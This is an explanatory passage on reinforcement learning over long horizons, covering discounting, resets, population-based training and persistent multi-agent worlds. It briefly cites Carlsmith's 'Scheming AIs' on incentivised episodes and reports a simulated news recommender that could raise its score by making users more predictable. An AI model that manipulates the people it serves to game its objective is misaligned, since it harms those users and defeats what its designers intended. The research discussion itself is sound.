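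A hierarchy shortens the path by reducing the number of decisions at the upper level. One policy chooses an intermediate goal, such as a cleared field, and another chooses the individual actions that lead to it. If the upper policy decides once every 40 steps, a strategy that takes 25 years requires 25 decisions at that level instead of 1,000. Longer steps can have a similar effect, as in the crop-rotation task, where the agent made one decision a year.

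Park and colleagues compared such methods on difficult simulated robot tasks, with datasets of up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual size. All four standard methods failed completely on the hardest of the four tasks, which involved moving eight cubes. Networks with up to 35 times as many parameters did not solve the problem. Multi-step returns improved the results substantially, and the best method overall, SHARSA, combines them with a hierarchy of policies.

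OpenAI came to a different conclusion in 2019. It had expected Dota 2 to require new ideas such as hierarchies, but wrote that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale. The tasks may explain the difference. OpenAI Five received frequent rewards and kept gathering new experience with its latest policy, while the robot agents learned from fixed records and a signal that showed only whether they had reached the goal. A strategy that earns no reward for many seasons is more like the robot tasks, so more computation alone may not be enough to learn it.

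### Language models and a single final score

Reinforcement learning of language models usually sets γ to 1, so rewards are not discounted. Each step adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. In mathematical tasks, a program typically scores the finished answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average undiscounted return is the share of answers that are right.

This avoids much of the usual difficulty of a high γ. The return is always 0 or 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25 however long the answer is, and no correct value estimate can be above 1. GRPO, the algorithm that trained the language model to rotate crops, doesn't use a value estimate, so it can't accumulate bootstrapping errors.

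Credit assignment remains difficult. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether it was a crucial deduction or a filler word. If one decision raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 60%, distinguishing that effect from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 200 answers with the decision and 200 without it. If an answer contains ten times as many decisions and each matters a tenth as much, it would take about 20,000 answers with a given decision and 20,000 without it.

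In an early one-against-one version of OpenAI's Dota 2 system, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times as slowly as one that also received rewards during the game. It reached a skill rating of 70, about semi-professional level, while the best agent with the additional rewards reached 90.

Some researchers have brought discounting back to make answers shorter. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the score for a right answer by γ for every token of reasoning. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one with the shortest successful answers among the most accurate policies. This is Blackwell optimality applied to a limited set of policies.

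How close γ must be to 1 depends on the strategies being compared. Suppose a model can reason for 500 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time. The longer reasoning has the higher discounted return only if γ is above 0.9997. If the extra accuracy takes 10,000 more tokens instead of 400, the threshold is about 0.99999.

The table shows their results for two models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and MATH, a harder set.

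| Test and model | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | −22% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | −13% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | −22% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | −22% |

For each model, Ayoub and colleagues chose the setting with the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. In a separate experiment, a γ that was too low reduced accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers or left out formatting that the checking program required.

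At γ = 1, episode length determines which strategies can earn a reward. Ayoub and colleagues limited answers to between 786 and 4,096 tokens in their main experiments. In the experiment that varied γ, a smaller model hit the limit so often that they raised it to 1,536 tokens. A chain of reasoning that needs 2,000 tokens would still hit that limit before reaching an answer, so training would not reward the model for starting it.

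## Payoffs that arrive after the episode ends

An agent gets no reward for reasoning that is cut off by a token limit, or for clearing a field in the last year of an episode, because the episode ends before the payoff. Training can still produce behaviour whose payoff comes only later, even in learners with a discount factor of zero.

### What a reset removes

A reset normally removes the incentive to invest for later episodes. It restores the world, so the cleared field disappears and can't affect later rewards. The learning algorithm also stops counting rewards when the episode ends, so it wouldn't credit the clearing even if the field survived. Treating the time limit as an interruption adds an estimate of later rewards, but the reset still removes the field.

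Agents may still do work that could only pay off after the reset. The farming agents, for example, had no reason to stop weeding in the last summer, because they could not tell it from earlier ones. For agents to learn an investment that never pays off within an episode, something they change must survive the reset, and training must respond to the later rewards. What survives can be a small part of the world. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents kept their positions between episodes, so finishing beside the pool could give an agent a head start in the next one.

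Designers may not notice that training has created such an incentive. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the intuitive episode, such as the steps between two resets, from the incentivised episode, the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results. The incentivised episode can be longer.

### Counting later rewards on purpose

Designers can also deliberately extend the objective beyond a reset. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* compares simulated robots that reset whenever they fall. Some were trained to maximise reward only up to the fall, while others were trained to maximise rewards after it as well, with a penalty of 10 for each fall. With the SAC algorithm, a humanoid robot trained on later rewards fell 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times for one that wasn't, but it earned 8.0 per step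 instead of 6.2. It could run recklessly because a fall no longer ended its rewards. This shows how much behaviour can depend on whether rewards after a reset count, although the robot was not investing in a later payoff.

An agent may keep its memory even if a reset restores the whole world, so information gathered in one episode can be useful in the next. Some methods train agents on trials of several episodes in the same environment. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) sets aside the first episode of each trial for exploration and maximises the rewards of the later episodes. It describes a common approach in which the algorithm passes credit for later rewards back through the agent's memory to its actions in the first episode.

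This objective favours giving up early reward to learn something useful, but agents may not discover that. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman, 2023) reports that existing methods that maximise total reward over all episodes get stuck and fail to explore when exploration reduces reward in the early episodes. Suppose that testing an unknown seed lowers reward by 1 in the first episode and can raise it by 0.5 in each of the next five. The test is worthwhile only for an agent that already knows how to use the result, and an agent that has not yet learned this just loses 1. Norman's method trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, and it does significantly better on such tasks.

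### Learning to invest at γ = 0

Selection among learners can favor investment that the objective does not reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a simple test. At each step, the learner either cooperates with its future self or defects. The table gives its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
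| Defected at the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, exactly as in the sowing example in the first section, so it is worthwhile at any γ above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner should always defect. Each step is in effect its own episode, but the environment is not reset between steps.

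The learner observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that determines how often it defects. With REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more common, learners almost always ended up defecting, as intended.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including what they have learned, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. In this experiment, learners were ranked by their reward at the last step of the interval.

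With this addition, learners in large populations often cooperated, especially when the intervals were short. A learner that cooperates with probability p at every step earns −0.5(1−p) per step on average, so steady cooperators earn 0 and steady defectors earn −0.5. REINFORCE favours defecting because it compares the two actions at the same step, but selection favours cooperators because it compares whole learners, whose present rewards include the effects of their past actions. Short intervals give selection more chances to counteract REINFORCE, and a population of 1,000 is more likely than one of ten to include unusually cooperative learners.

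Selection had this effect even when it happened after every step. To separate possible causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so optimising over a longer period is one sufficient cause.

Q-learning with γ = 0 can keep cooperating for a different reason, even without selection. This learner averages the rewards it has received for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Because each reward also depends on the previous action, repeated cooperation earns 0 per step, while repeated defection earns −0.5. The average for cooperating therefore includes the benefits of earlier cooperation. An occasional defection during a cooperative run earns 0.5, but if the learner switches to defecting, the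 −0.5 rewards that follow soon pull the average for defecting back down.

In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning cooperated most of the time, typically on 80% to 90% of steps. The behaviour persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. It depended on starting the learner with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5, and starting the environment as if the learner had just cooperated. Without this start, the learner always settled on defecting. The learner also makes this mistake only if it can't observe its previous action, because defecting earns 0.5 more in either row of the table.

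The payoff in this test comes at the next step, and learners do not have to discover a sequence of actions. Selecting for a slow investment would be much harder. If clearing a field lowered reward for ten intervals before raising it, the learners that cleared fields would score worse in ten rounds of selection, and others would probably replace them before the benefit arrived. Copying successful agents in the farming society could not favour such investments across episodes either, because each episode began with a newly seeded grid.

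### Moving learners between environments

To remove the unintended incentive, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment, moving to a new one after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next learner's score instead of its own. This resembles a shared fishery in which someone else always catches the fish an agent spares.

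Swapping usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, and Q-learning always defected. But with only ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news service. Showing an article to a type of user increased those users' interest in the topic and changed how often they returned. The recommender's task was to predict which articles users would click, but it could also improve its score by making users more predictable. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it made learning worse.

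Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best action in one may be wrong in another. Farms would diverge too, because some agents would enrich their soil and others would exhaust it.

### Foragers that evolve in a persistent world

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, removed resets and rewards. They extended the apple-picking game of Perolat and colleagues to a map of 80,000 cells with up to 1,000 agents and ran it for a million steps. Food occasionally appears anywhere, but it grows up to about 40 times as fast next to existing food. Some latitudes are more fertile than others.

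An agent loses 0.025 units of energy per step and gains 1 from each item of food, so it needs to eat about once every 40 steps. It can store at most 3 units. If it keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces an offspring on the same cell, which inherits its neural network with small random changes. An agent dies after 200 steps with too little energy, or at the age of 650 steps. Its network has a memory, but the weights do not change during its life.

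A network in this system spreads if the agents that carry it survive and reproduce. No part of the system adds up discounted rewards or traces them back to actions. Offspring start where their parent lives, so food that an agent spares can feed its descendants after its death. Selection could therefore favour an investment that no individual lives to benefit from. Something like discounting remains while the population grows, because early offspring start reproducing sooner.

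The energy limit also means that an agent with full reserves loses nothing by leaving food uneaten, whereas every apple in the original game added to an agent's reward.

Three of the five runs ended in collapse. In the run that Hamon and colleagues analyse most closely, food was plentiful at first, and the agents travelled widely in nearly straight lines, eating whatever they came across. As food became scarcer, a second type of agent, which stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread, became more common from about step 200,000. Both types survived to the end, but agents had stripped most of the map of food, and large patches remained only in a few places.

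Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 agents from the end of this run, one at a time, in small worlds where food did not regrow. They divided each test into periods of 20 steps and counted how often an agent ate when it could see food. Nine of the 50 ate less readily when food was abundant than when it was scarce. Like the predator that spared prey unable to reproduce, these agents followed a rule that did not depend on seeing regrowth.

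The test is weak evidence that the agents were saving food for later. An agent that ate one item every 40 steps, just enough to maintain its energy, would eat in only half of the periods in a rich world, where food is always in view. In a poor world, it might have to eat at every opportunity. The same rule would produce the observed difference even if the agent gained nothing from regrowth.

Competition weakened the restraint. When the agents could reproduce during the test, average consumption rose as new agents appeared, although the group later slowed down and spread out. In the other run that Hamon and colleagues describe, agents stripped nearly all the patches, and travellers dominated except for brief periods. Selection in a persistent world can therefore sustain some restraint, but it lasted in only one of five runs.

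*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), another simulation without regular resets, lets agents improve the land. The evolving agents can spend energy to make a cell more fertile, either directly or by programming robots, but the land slowly returns to its original state unless it is maintained. During a run of about 65,000 steps, the agents created diagonal strips of productive land and moved along them, and their energy use rose sharply. Later the strips broke up and energy use fell.

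Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture. It is closer to an investment than leaving food uneaten is, because improving land uses energy. However, they do not report how long an improvement took to return the energy spent on it, or whether the agents that made it were the ones that benefited. They also warn that results vary greatly with the starting conditions.

### Learning within a single lifetime

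Evolution can continue after many agents have made fatal mistakes, but a single learner in a world without resets may get only one chance. If it wipes out a fish stock, it can never try a better policy. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* notes that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if the agent can enter a bad situation it can't escape. Resets let an agent experience a stock's collapse thousands of times and learn to avoid it, but they also limit which payoffs count.

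Resets can also help when recovery is possible. The same study found that a robot learning to stand up often got stuck in one posture, and occasional random resets freed it. The angle of a simulated swimmer's body could keep growing past a full turn, so its network kept receiving unfamiliar inputs. Random resets improved SAC's result, measured relative to random behaviour, about fifteenfold. Measuring the angle within a single turn improved it about elevenfold without resets. A farming agent that observed the number of years since the start would have the same problem, because that number also keeps growing.

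A world that changes by itself can partly replace resets. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents to hunt, scavenge, make salads and build tools on a small grid. The agents got a reward only for completing a task. In one task, they had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them. Without resets, agents in an unchanging world often got stuck in corners and later solved none of the test tasks. With resets at least every 200 steps, they solved 12%. When the training world changed more by itself, success rose to 70% without resets and 95% with them.

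A changing world helped the agents by bringing them into more varied situations. In a tool-making task, an agent acting at random took 908 steps on average to earn its first reward in the unchanging world and 657 in the changing one. But too much change made planning harder, and agents did worse when objects moved with a probability of 0.5 per step than with a probability of 0.1.

An easier start also helped. In the hunting task, Co-Reyes and colleagues added deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had eaten these, only deer that fled remained, so it could improve its hunting gradually. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations was not enough for the agent to solve the tool-making task in an unchanging world.

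Seasons might help in a similar way, since winter changes a field whatever the agent does. But Co-Reyes and colleagues tested random changes rather than a regular cycle, and their tasks take only a few dozen steps to complete. The experiments show how an agent can start learning without resets, but they don't show how it could learn to make an investment that takes many seasons to pay off.

Such an investment would also require a high γ, which remains a problem in these settings. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually reduced the reward per step. For the humanoid robot that reset when it fell, the reward dropped by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. The swimmer was an exception, and its reward rose to about eight times as much under two of the four algorithms. Subtracting the average reward reduced the harm from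 a high γ but did not eliminate it.

### Slow regrowth and changing rewards in Forager

Tang and colleagues designed Forager for agents that must keep learning in a single, uninterrupted run. The agent collects mushrooms on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and sees only the square area around it. In one version, a region on the left contains morels, which are worth 30 but regrow slowly. A region on the right contains fast-growing mushrooms worth 1 or −1. The best policy is to collect the good mushrooms on the right and cross to the left whenever the morels have regrown.

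A DQN agent with a view 15 squares wide learned to do this almost as well as a search program with access to the whole map. With a view 7 squares wide, it rarely visited the morels, and with 3 or 5 it wandered without much purpose. The discount factor was 0.99 in every case, so discounting alone can't explain the failure. The agent had no memory, and with a narrow view it could not detect when the morels had regrown. Tang and colleagues saw no sign that it learned to make trips to check.

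In a second version, the values of the mushrooms in two regions switched periodically, like a change of season. PPO adapted less and less well over 10 million steps, a problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network loses its ability to learn. Pulling the network's weights towards their initial values prevented the decline. A version of PPO with memory did best and performed almost as well as the search program.

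When Tang and colleagues stopped the agent's learning halfway through, its performance dropped sharply. It had still been relying on relearning after each switch, although its memory could in principle have let it learn one policy that covered both seasons. Relearning lets an agent keep up with the seasons without planning for them.

The hardest version has four regions, each with its own species of mushroom. Each species' value changes in a cycle of 10,000 to a million steps, and a signal regularly indicates the best region. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, a new species with different rewards replaces it. After 10 million steps, no learning agent did better than a program that searched only the visible area, although the program had the advantage of knowing the current values.

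This failure is mainly evidence about memory, navigation and quick adaptation. If the agents used γ = 0.99, as in the other experiments, their effective horizon was 100 steps, and even the shortest cycle was 100 times as long. They would then have had almost no incentive to plan from one cycle to the next. Even with a longer horizon, they would have had little experience to learn from, because the longest cycle could repeat only ten times in the run.
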